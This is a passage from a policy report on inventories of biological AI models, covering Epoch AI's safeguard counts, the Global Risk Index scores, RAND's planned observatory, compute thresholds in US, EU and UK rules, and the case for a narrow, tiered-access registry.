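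- **Other models with safeguards:** 65% use post-training techniques, 35% filter training data and 6% filter inputs or outputs in use. These fit 11, 6 and 1 out of 17.

The two groups add up to 38, as they should. The same method gives counts for risk assessments and tests, because Epoch AI reports that frontier LLMs make up 60% of the models with assessments and 68% of those with tests. All the counts below except the total of 1,196 are reconstructed from rounded percentages.

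| | All models | Frontier LLMs | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the database | 1,196 | 22 | 1,174 |
| Any safeguard | 38 | 21 | 17 (1.4%) |
| Risk assessment | 30 | 18 | 12 (1.0%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 28 | 19 | 9 (0.8%) |

Including frontier LLMs more than doubled Epoch AI's headline figure. For specialised biological models, the relevant figure is 1.4%. The 17 models behind that figure include Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3.

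Surprisingly, 11 of the 17 use post-training techniques, even though an ordinary protein model does not take written requests that it could learn to refuse. Some of the 11 may be chatbot-based research agents, which Epoch AI does not class as frontier LLMs.

Safeguards are much more common among the 72 notable models, 25 of which (35%) have them. If all 22 frontier LLMs are notable, then four of the other 50 notable models, which are biological models and agents, have safeguards (8%). On the same assumption, about 1.2% of the 1,124 models that are not notable would have them. Prominent developers may be more careful, but Epoch AI's researchers also reviewed the notable models by hand and may have found safeguards that the language model would have missed.

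The results do not show whether safeguards are becoming more common, because they cannot be compared fairly with the 2025 figure. That year Villalobos and Atanasov reported safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, which would suggest little change if compared with 3.2% and a fall if compared with 1.4%. But they counted risk evaluations as safeguards, and the dataset was weighted towards frontier models, where they found that safeguards were more common, whereas the 2026 search brought in hundreds of obscure models.

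### Why few safeguards need not mean high risk

Many biological AI models may need no safeguards. A program that checks the quality of sequencing data, for example, would be little help to someone who wants to make a virus more contagious. The Frontier Model Forum leaves many analytic and defensive tools out of its main focus for this reason. A regulator needs to know how many of the dangerous models have safeguards, which can't be worked out from the share of all models that have them.

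The overall share of models with safeguards doesn't show how many of the dangerous ones have them. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 models, 50 could help someone cause serious harm and 14, or 1.4% of the list, have safeguards. The share of dangerous models with safeguards could then be anywhere from zero to 28%, depending on how many of the 14 are among the 50. Epoch AI could narrow this range by reporting safeguards separately for each category, starting with models that predict the properties of pathogens. Outsiders have to request the data to do this themselves, because the public database omits it.

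Papers may also leave out safeguards, or the reason for having none. Machine-learning conferences often require a checklist, and one version has a question about safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* and *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) both answer "N/A", which means, under the checklist's guidelines, that the paper poses no such risk. The first paper justifies its answer on the grounds that the method builds on existing tools and involves no new pretrained generative model. The second does so on the grounds that the work releases no new data or models "with potential societal concerns".

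Both answers may be right, though the authors are judging their own work. Under Epoch AI's rules, either paper would get the same value, "None described", as a paper whose authors had never thought about misuse. A separate value for "judged unnecessary", recorded with the reason, would distinguish these cases. It would also help to look beyond papers, as Shiying. H and ptnhean did by using developers' public statements, which Epoch AI's automated pipeline did not read.

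A recorded safeguard may not work. Epoch AI did not assess how effective the safeguards are, and warns that the presence of one is not evidence that a model can't be used for harm. This matters most for models with open weights, because Maiwald and colleagues found that retraining can undo the filtering of training data. An entry of "training data curation" therefore represents weaker protection for a model with public weights than for one that stays on its developer's computers, so the safeguards field is best read together with the access field.

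Tests and risk assessments are even weaker evidence, because they count regardless of what the developer found. A developer could discover that a model has a dangerous ability, release it anyway and still have an evaluation on record. Developers who take precautions may also do so because their models are unusually capable. The open version of ESM3, for example, was trained on filtered data, yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the ESM3 family could fall under the European Union's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models.

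Barriers outside the model can also stop an attacker, even one who used a model with no safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from an AI model as one small step on a long path, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release a biological agent. Her team recommends barriers along the whole path, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

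Researchers disagree about how much risk biological AI models add. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* cites some who think today's tools are highly capable but unlikely to increase real-world risk, and others who think AI tools are very likely to help people develop chemical or biological weapons. In 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. The 1.4% figure is good evidence that few developers document precautions, but it doesn't measure how much risk the models add.

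### How the Global Risk Index scored 57 tools

The Global Risk Index, which Toby Webster and colleagues published in September 2025, assesses misuse potential more directly. Zakaria divides the work into six steps, of which the first three produced the 57 finalists. The team then surveyed the field, including where the tools came from and which steps towards harm they could assist. In the fifth step, it assessed each tool in two ways:

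- **Misuse-relevant capabilities:** what the tool can do that would help someone cause harm.
- **Maturity and availability:** how developed the tool is, and how easily people can get it.

The last step combined these assessments into a composite score, which placed each tool in one of three groups:

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
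| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action, case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

According to RAND, several of the red tools have functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Manlangit and colleagues report that protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category. That category may have had more finalists, so a typical protein engineering tool isn't necessarily more dangerous than a typical pathogen model.

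It makes sense to include availability, because a ranking by capability alone would put a model that never leaves one laboratory above a slightly weaker one that anybody can download. But the result then depends on how the two assessments are combined. Suppose a team scores both from 1 to 5 (an invented scale, not the index's own). Tool A gets 5 for capability and 1 for availability, while tool B gets 3 for both. If the team adds the scores, the tools tie at 6. If it multiplies them, B scores 9 and A scores 5. If it flags every tool with a capability score of 5, it flags only A. Zakaria's slides give neither the formula nor the cut-offs between the colours, so readers cannot reproduce a rating from the slides alone.

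A composite score also does not show which problem a regulator faces. Tool A needs good security around its weights. Tool B's weights may already be public, so testing what the model can do and strengthening later barriers to misuse may be more useful. A regulator should therefore ask for both scores as well as the colour.

Ratings need dates because a model's availability can change suddenly. Google DeepMind began giving AlphaFold 3's weights to academics in November 2024, which made the model easier to obtain but no better at predicting structures. A rating from October 2024 would have been out of date a month later.

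*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds a third factor, the possible consequences of the biological function involved. Two equally capable and available tools might differ greatly in these consequences if one affects how a pathogen spreads and the other affects how a crop grows. The index may already cover some of this factor under misuse-relevant capabilities. The review describes its risk tiers as heuristic and treats risk as context-dependent. For example, it puts AI agents that carry out laboratory work in its "High" tier because of their autonomy rather than how sophisticated their outputs are.

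The index and Epoch AI's study use different lists of tools, so their percentages can't be combined to show how many high-risk tools have safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites them in quick succession. In the index, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and in Epoch AI's study, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A reader might conclude that almost none of the dangerous tools have safeguards, but 3% of 375 is about 11 tools, which could include most of the 13 red tools or none of them.

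Outsiders can't check how many of the 13 red tools have safeguards, because the index does not name its finalists. Its makers and Epoch AI, who have already worked together on search terms, could compare their records privately and publish that number, which would be more useful to a regulator than either percentage.

### RAND's planned observatory

The index describes the field at one moment, and RAND designed the Risk Index Observatory to keep the assessments current. Under the plan, a language model would make a preliminary judgement of each new tool's risk from its technical description, and experts would review the most urgent cases. The observatory would assess capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse, as the index does, identify sectors and regions that need closer attention, and give governments early warning of dangerous new capabilities.

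The first screening is probably the weakest point, because it relies on a language model that has only the developers' own descriptions to work from. If developers present a tool as a vaccine tool and do not discuss what else it could do, the system might rank it low and no expert would review it. RAND could estimate how often this happens by having experts review a random sample of low-ranked tools.

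A developer using the planned calculator would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, then receive an estimate of the risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. This could be especially useful before release, when a research group can still decide to keep the weights private or offer access through a website. The group could enter each option and compare the results.

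The same feature would let a developer adjust the answers until the estimate looked acceptable. RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate, and an inventory should not treat it as one. At most, a compiler could record that a developer had used it, with the date and the answers entered. RAND describes the estimate as "calibrated", but checking that would require tests of what real models can do, and few such tests exist.

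### Catalogues and capability tests

The most serious objection to relying on inventories stems from this shortage of tests. In *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, Aharony (2026) argues that a catalogue can record a model's size, access status and reported safeguards, but may not show what the model enables someone to do. Regulators who lack direct measurements may rely on size, openness or developers' claims instead. Size is a particularly poor substitute, because larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones.

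There seems to be less published work on the security-relevant abilities of specialised biological models than on those of chatbots. For chatbots, Aharony lists several tests of biological ability and a randomised trial of how much they help novices with biological work. Aharony attributes the gap partly to a shortage of people with the right skills. Many who have those skills are still in academic training or work for companies that pay well.

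In the bacteriophage experiment with Evo 2, researchers synthesised 285 designs and got 16 working viruses, a success rate of about 6%. Nobody could have worked out that rate from the model's parameter count, training data and access status, so it had to be measured directly. Much remains uncertain, because the result may not carry over to viruses that infect people.

Aharony is unsure how large the gap in the research is, and accepts that a single experiment might show it to be small. More measurements might also matter less than expected if laboratory skill and equipment remain the main barriers to an attack, and some results would be dangerous to publish. Even so, the basic objection is correct, because neither Epoch AI's database nor the index involves running models to measure what they can do.

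Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to examine more closely, and recommends urgent testing of the priority ones. This is the best argument for having a list. If a thorough test took one team two weeks, testing all 1,131 tools in the index would take more than 40 years, while testing the 13 rated red would take six months. Without a list, evaluators would probably test the models they had already heard of, and might never find a little-known model trained on pathogen data.

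But this only works if the list rarely gives dangerous models a low rating, so evaluators should test some low-rated models too. Suppose they test 10 of the 29 tools rated as needing no immediate action, chosen at random, and find nothing dangerous. That would be somewhat reassuring, but as many as 6 of the 29 could still be dangerous at the 95% confidence level. They would have to test more of the 29 to rule out several mistakes.

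An inventory can also help evaluators choose which models to test next. If they find a worrying ability in a base model such as ESM-2, they can follow the links between entries to find its fine-tuned versions. Each version needs its own test because further training can strengthen or weaken the ability.

Testing models one at a time will miss some risks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an AI agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that evaluators would not see by examining either alone. Epoch AI's field for the models that an agent uses could help evaluators choose which combinations to test, but it lists only the connections that developers describe in their papers. Users can connect an agent to other tools after its release.

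Inventories would also need a field for test results. Epoch AI's instructions cover whether a developer tested for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders took part, but include no separate field for the outcome. A more useful entry would give the ability tested, the model version, the date, who ran the test and what they found. If the details were too dangerous to publish, the entry could still record that a test had taken place and who held the results.

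## What regulators can do with an inventory

A regulator can use an inventory to see which models a rule would cover before the rule takes effect. For example, the US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²³ operations on "primarily biological sequence data". Three months later, Epoch AI compared the models in its first list with that threshold. One model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the threshold by a factor of about six, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten below it.

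### Models close to the threshold

Those counts depend on estimates of training compute, and some of the models were close enough to the threshold for an ordinary error to matter. Epoch AI's label "Confident" means that the true value should be within 3 times the estimate with 90% probability, and "Likely" means within 10 times. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the estimate, the chance that a model really exceeded 10²³ operations is:

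| Estimated compute (FLOP) | If "Confident" | If "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ (xTrimoPGLM-100B) | over 99% | 90% |
| 9 × 10²² (largest ESM-2) | 44% | 47% |
| 5 × 10²² | 15% | 31% |
| 3 × 10²² | 4% | 19% |
| 1 × 10²² | under 0.1% | 5% |

xTrimoPGLM-100B was almost certainly above the threshold, while the status of the largest ESM-2 was close to a coin toss. Suppose that a dozen models were spread evenly, on the same logarithmic scale, between 10²² and 10²³. One or two of them would really have been above the threshold if all the estimates were "Confident", and about three if all were "Likely".

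Developers could settle most of these cases from their own training records, which is an advantage of a legal duty to report. They would still need a rule for counting, because the order did not specify whether to include operations performed by a model's earlier developers. If a laboratory trained the largest ESM-2 for another 2 × 10²² operations, the total for the finished model would be about 1.1 × 10²³, but the laboratory itself would have performed only a fifth of the threshold amount.

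It was also unclear who had to report and which models were covered. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) required "companies" to report models, but required "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" to report large computing clusters, so a university could have argued that it did not have to report a model. The order also defined the dual-use foundation models it was meant to cover as having at least tens of billions of parameters, yet the clause with the thresholds applied to "any model". Biohub's later ESMC 6B, with 6 billion parameters and 2.37 × 10²³ operations, would meet the threshold but not the definition.

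The separate rule on computing clusters would not have filled these gaps. It applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 768 chips used for xTrimoPGLM-100B had a combined peak speed of about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, roughly one four-hundredth of the threshold.

### How a general model could escape the rule

The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Epoch AI gave the example of a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ operations on about 10 trillion tokens. Even if the training data included all known protein sequences, about 1.4 trillion tokens, they would make up only 14% of it. The developer would not have to report the model, because it would not be primarily biological and would be well below the 10²⁶ threshold for other models.

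The same model would still get a great deal of biological training. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so about 14% of the 10²⁵ operations, or 1.4 × 10²⁴, would go into protein sequences, fourteen times the threshold for a dedicated biological model. Epoch AI suggested, but did not test, that such a model might match or exceed smaller, purely biological ones.

Repeated data makes "primarily" even harder to apply, because the order did not specify whether to count repeats. Suppose the developer runs through the protein sequences ten times and the other 8.6 trillion tokens once. Proteins are still 14% of the distinct data but make up 62% of the tokens the model processes.

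A regulator could close the gap by counting only the operations spent on biological sequences, whatever else is in the dataset. A threshold of 10²³ operations would then cover the general-purpose model in Epoch AI's example once biological sequences made up 1% of its training. But the rule might also cover ordinary chatbots whose developers had included a few scientific databases.

Galactica's status was already in dispute. Epoch AI thought that the model, which was trained mostly on text, probably fell outside the biological rule. GovAI later listed Galactica, xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 as the three publicly known models that appeared to exceed the biological threshold, though GovAI may have considered only the amount of computing.

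### What happened to the US rule

The US government began collecting reports before it had decided how to handle biological models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The agency therefore needed a list of likely developers before it could send the survey. For biology, where the developers are mostly scattered university groups, an inventory would have been an obvious starting point for such a list.

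In September 2024 BIS proposed permanent quarterly reporting. The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold but left models above the biological threshold to "a separate survey". President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025).

### The law in December 2026

None of the three jurisdictions below appears to have a general duty to report specialised biological models.

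| Jurisdiction | Main rules and policies | Are specialised biological models covered? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Largely voluntary federal measures, and state law for large AI developers | No federal reporting duty |
| European Union | AI Act | Possibly a few broad models, but probably not most |
| United Kingdom | Strategies, voluntary codes and government research | No reporting duty |

Manlangit and colleagues examined 14 US federal and state instruments in April 2026 and found no replacement for the biosecurity parts of the revoked order. Rules on research with dangerous pathogens apply to particular organisms and experiments, and federal guidance on synthetic DNA applies when somebody orders a sequence, so neither applies when a model produces a design. California's SB 53 places duties on large AI developers but does not specifically address biology.

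More recent federal orders have other priorities. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by linking American leadership in AI to national and economic security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order (No. 14409) as continuing a largely voluntary approach and focusing mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* also describes the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary.

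Congress may act on synthetic DNA orders before it acts on biological AI models. According to NTI, the most significant recent policy development was the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which two senators introduced in February 2026. Leading AI companies have urged Congress to require screening of all synthetic DNA orders, but Hindustan Times reported in November that no such law had passed. Screening could stop a dangerous order, but the government would not learn from it which models exist.

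**European Union.** The AI Act could in principle cover a biological model as a high-risk system or as a general-purpose model. GovAI considered the high-risk classification unlikely in 2024, because it depends on what developers intend a system to do, and no developer intends a protein model for weapons. The Act's list of high-risk areas does not include biological weapons, and the European Commission cannot add a new area on its own.

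The general-purpose route is less certain. The Act refers to models that can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and GovAI thought it unclear whether a model that does many biological jobs would qualify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts adaptable biological foundation models as general-purpose AI, but its definition has no legal force. The 2026 paper on ESM3 argues that the largest models of this kind could also count as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Evo 2, which had the largest publicly documented training run of any biological model, used less than a quarter of that amount. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the boundary may become clearer as it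 uses them.

**United Kingdom.** Manlangit and colleagues found four relevant British documents, all of them strategies, progress reports or voluntary codes. The AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, adds money and expertise. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million on top of the government's £100 million, but it mentions no requirement for developers to register their models.

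### Estimating whom a rule would cover

An inventory lets a regulator try out several versions of a rule. With the largest models in the public record, the 2023 threshold would now cover at least five:

| Model | Developer's base | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| EDEN | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
| ESM3 | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
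| xTrimoPGLM-100B | China | Yes | No | No |
| ESMC 6B | United States | Yes | No | No |

A US rule alone would reach the developers of three of the five. If it applied only to companies, it might reach just one, EvolutionaryScale, because the Arc Institute and Biohub are research organisations. Limiting the rule to companies could therefore affect coverage as much as a tenfold change in the threshold.

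Location is harder to establish for the many smaller models. Manlangit and colleagues used the address of each paper's corresponding author to locate 361 protein engineering models. They placed 42 in the United States and listed no country for 258, so the American share of the full list could be from 12% to 83%. A regulator who wants to know how many domestic laboratories a rule would affect should fill in the missing countries before relying on the count.

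### Choosing models to test

Testers with a small budget can use an inventory to choose which of more than a thousand models to test. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, they could start with models that predict the properties of pathogens, searching both the primary category field and the field that lists all suitable categories. They could add the 38 models trained on GISAID's influenza and coronavirus sequences, many of which may already be in that group. Next they could give priority to models with open weights, without dropping those whose weights field is blank, since a blank does not mean the model is closed. Where several models are similar fine-tunes of one base, testing one first would show whether the others need urgent attention.

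Regulators cannot learn from the inventory how to test the chosen models safely. GovAI points out that a chatbot tester mostly checks for knowledge that experts already have, whereas a test of a biological model might produce a new and dangerous design. Testers might have to make the design to find out whether it works. They can reduce this danger by reviewing published results first, then using harmless substitutes such as viruses that infect only bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers often rely on such substitutes, partly because experiments closer to weapons work could breach national laws or international treaties.

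### Finding widely reused base models

About a third of the fine-tunes in Epoch AI's database (87 of 253) are based on four models: ESM-2, ProtBERT, AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2. A government that wanted to discuss training data or release plans with the developers of influential models could start with the few groups that produce these.

A regulator would have the most influence before a model is released, since the developer can't change copies that other groups have already adapted. After release, the regulator could still use the links between inventory entries to decide whom to warn about a problem.

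Compute thresholds may also miss widely reused models. ESM-2 is the most widely reused base model in the database, but training its largest version probably took slightly less than 10²³ operations, so the 2023 rule might have missed it. Problems in a widely reused model can spread further, though wide reuse does not in itself make a model dangerous.

### How official bodies have used inventories

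The best-documented uses are in reports that inform policy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the Global Risk Index to chart the growing number of biological tools, and quotes headline figures from both inventories on misuse potential, openness and safeguards. It then describes a "difficult choice" between restricting open biological tools and supporting their development for beneficial purposes.

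The same report shows how a figure can reach policymakers without its context. Its summary of key information states that "most biological AI tools are open-weight", but the openness figure it cites later, 61.5%, covers only the 13 tools that the index rated of highest concern. Epoch AI's database, published in the same month, records open weights for about 23% of models. Neither inventory establishes the claim, though it could still be true because papers often don't mention that weights are available.

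The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used an inventory more directly when it based its 2026 analysis of 480 biological AI systems on Epoch AI's dataset. These uses are all descriptive. There seems to be no public record of a regulator using an inventory to enforce a rule or to choose which models to test.

### The argument for a mandatory registry

Inventories leave out whatever developers choose not to publish, which is the main reason to consider a legal duty to report. The argument for one has five premises:

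1. Some biological AI models could substantially help someone who wants to cause serious harm.
2. A government could reduce that risk if it knew about those models early enough.
3. Public sources do not give governments enough information about them.
4. A legal duty would supply what is missing.
5. A rule can pick out the relevant models at a reasonable cost.

Experts dispute how large the risk is. GovAI judges that most biological tools pose limited risks but that some could enable deadlier attacks. That is weak support for banning a class of models, but a duty to provide information is much less restrictive and needs less evidence.

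Early reports help only if the government can act on them. After a report, officials might test the model, ask its developer to delay releasing the weights, or warn companies that screen DNA orders about a new kind of design. They would need staff who understand the reports and, in some cases, legal power to intervene. Reporting would also have to come before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The idea that early reports help governments act has had little testing, since the United States dropped its rule for biological models before it had a regular reporting system.

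The evidence that public sources fall short is much stronger. Inventories contain little about models that companies keep in-house, and many fields for published models are blank. NTI adds that a growing number of companies offer biological design services through websites or programming interfaces without revealing the weights and data. Limiting access may prevent some misuse, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the models can do.

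A legal duty would not produce complete information, because a developer who intended harm would ignore it. This gap matters less because the main concern is that someone will misuse a model built by a legitimate laboratory, and most such laboratories would probably comply with a clear rule.

### Objections to a registry

BIS estimated that its proposed system would take respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, although it expected the rule to cover only a small number of entities. Each would have had to report every quarter. An entity that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more consecutive reports, over nearly two years, confirming that nothing had changed. This would have been a burden for universities, where the student who built a model may have left by then.

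A single short report at the time of release would take much less work. About 840 new models appear worldwide each year, judging by Epoch AI's database. If each report took one to three hours, like a typical entry in the DOME registry, reporting on all of them would take about 840 to 2,500 hours a year. Legal advice, required tests and delays to publication would be larger burdens, but a registry that collected only existing information would avoid most of them.

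GovAI warns that developers might move to avoid regulation, and a national registry would miss foreign models in any case. The 2023 US executive order on AI tried to address part of this problem by directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. But the interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, with no lower figure for biology, so a foreign group could have rented American chips to train a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B without triggering a report.

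Lowering the biological threshold for cloud companies would close that gap, except for groups with their own chips. Funders and journals, many of which work across borders, could also require registration before they support or publish work. Coverage would still be incomplete, so a government would need an independent inventory to track foreign models.

A compute threshold is easy to write down but a weak guide to what a biological model can do. Regulators could instead define the duty to register by a model's function or training data. A registry might then cover models that design viral genomes or predict how mutations affect immune escape, along with models trained on the most sensitive pathogen data. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar approach by concentrating on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning.

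Such criteria are closer to the concern but harder to apply, because developers would have to judge their own models and two laboratories might reach different answers about similar ones. Published examples and a quick advice service would help. A regulator could also keep a compute threshold as a second test, so that developers had to report very large models even if they saw no dangerous use.

A developer could evade registration by adding enough text that a dataset is no longer "primarily" biological, dividing the training between two organisations, or describing a pathogen model only as a vaccine tool. Penalties and occasional audits would discourage this. An independent inventory would also help officials detect evasion, because they could ask why a published model that appears to meet the criteria is missing from the registry. This check would not find models that remain secret.

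In their advice to the British government, Smith and colleagues argued that nobody yet understood the risks and possible safeguards well enough to design regulation with the right scope. They recommended regular reviews of the scientific literature, consultation with experts and voluntary guidelines. GovAI also favours literature reviews as a first step. These reviews place almost no burden on developers and can begin at once, but they share an inventory's main limitation, which is that they miss unpublished models.

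*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares the feasibility and likely impact of proposals for reducing the risk. Its seven priorities include filters for biological design tools, better disease surveillance, and checks on design records before a company makes DNA, but not a model registry. That does not show that a registry would fail, and a list of developers could help officials promote some of these measures. But a government with limited funds would have to show that a registry was a better use of money than, for example, DNA screening, which also works against attackers who use no AI.

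On balance, the argument for a narrow registry is much stronger than for a comprehensive one. Registering every biological AI model would burden hundreds of groups whose tools pose little danger, and would make the important reports harder to find. A narrow registry would require companies and universities to submit a short report before releasing a few carefully defined kinds of model. This would avoid the worst of the burden and collect information that no inventory can. Regular literature reviews could supply the definitions, so a government can use both the reviews and a registry.

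### Public and restricted lists

Whoever holds the information also has to decide who may see it. Epoch AI publishes its 2026 database without the data on safeguards, which people with a "legitimate interest" can request. The Global Risk Index publishes its overall results but not the names of its 57 finalists. RAND plans to publish summaries for its Risk Index Observatory and share detailed assessments only with trusted government audiences. GovAI recommends that governments keep their literature-based risk assessments private, because even a review of published work could draw attention to dangerous information.

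Hiding whether a biological model has a documented safeguard achieves little, because an attacker who assumed it had none would almost always be right. Only 1.4% of the models in Epoch AI's database, excluding frontier LLMs, have a documented safeguard. Details of how a safeguard works, or how to defeat it, would be more sensitive.

The names of the index's 13 red-rated tools would probably be more useful to an attacker, because a published list would save a great deal of searching through the more than 1,100 tools that the team found. An expert could still identify some of them from the scientific literature, so withholding the names makes misuse slower and harder but does not prevent it.

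Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Manlangit and colleagues could search Epoch AI's data, so they were able to report that ProteinMPNN seemed to be missing from it. They could not check the index's finalists and had to build a substitute list. A developer may not know that its model has a red rating, and so can't correct an error or add a safeguard. The index's makers could solve that problem by telling each developer privately.

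A mandatory registry could be less open than today's inventories. BIS planned to treat everything companies reported as confidential, under a law that allows disclosure only if the President decides secrecy would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A single government file describing unreleased models and the security around their weights would be an attractive target for theft.

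The best solution is probably to set access field by field:

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Name, developer, release date, size and base model of a published model | Everyone |
| Public training datasets and access to weights | Everyone |
| Whether the developer reports a safeguard | Everyone, in most cases |
| Risk rating and the reasons for it | The developer, regulators and approved researchers |
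| Dangerous test results and weaknesses in safeguards | The developer and a small number of officials and testers |
| Unreleased models and security arrangements | The developer and the responsible agency |

NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* lists risk levels, tiered access and checks on users' legitimacy as the elements of managed access to biological tools. The same elements would suit a restricted list. Its owner should publish the rules for approving requests and allow appeals, since otherwise the owner could define "legitimate interest" for its own convenience. Independent reviewers with full access could check a random sample of the restricted entries and publish the error rate without naming any model.
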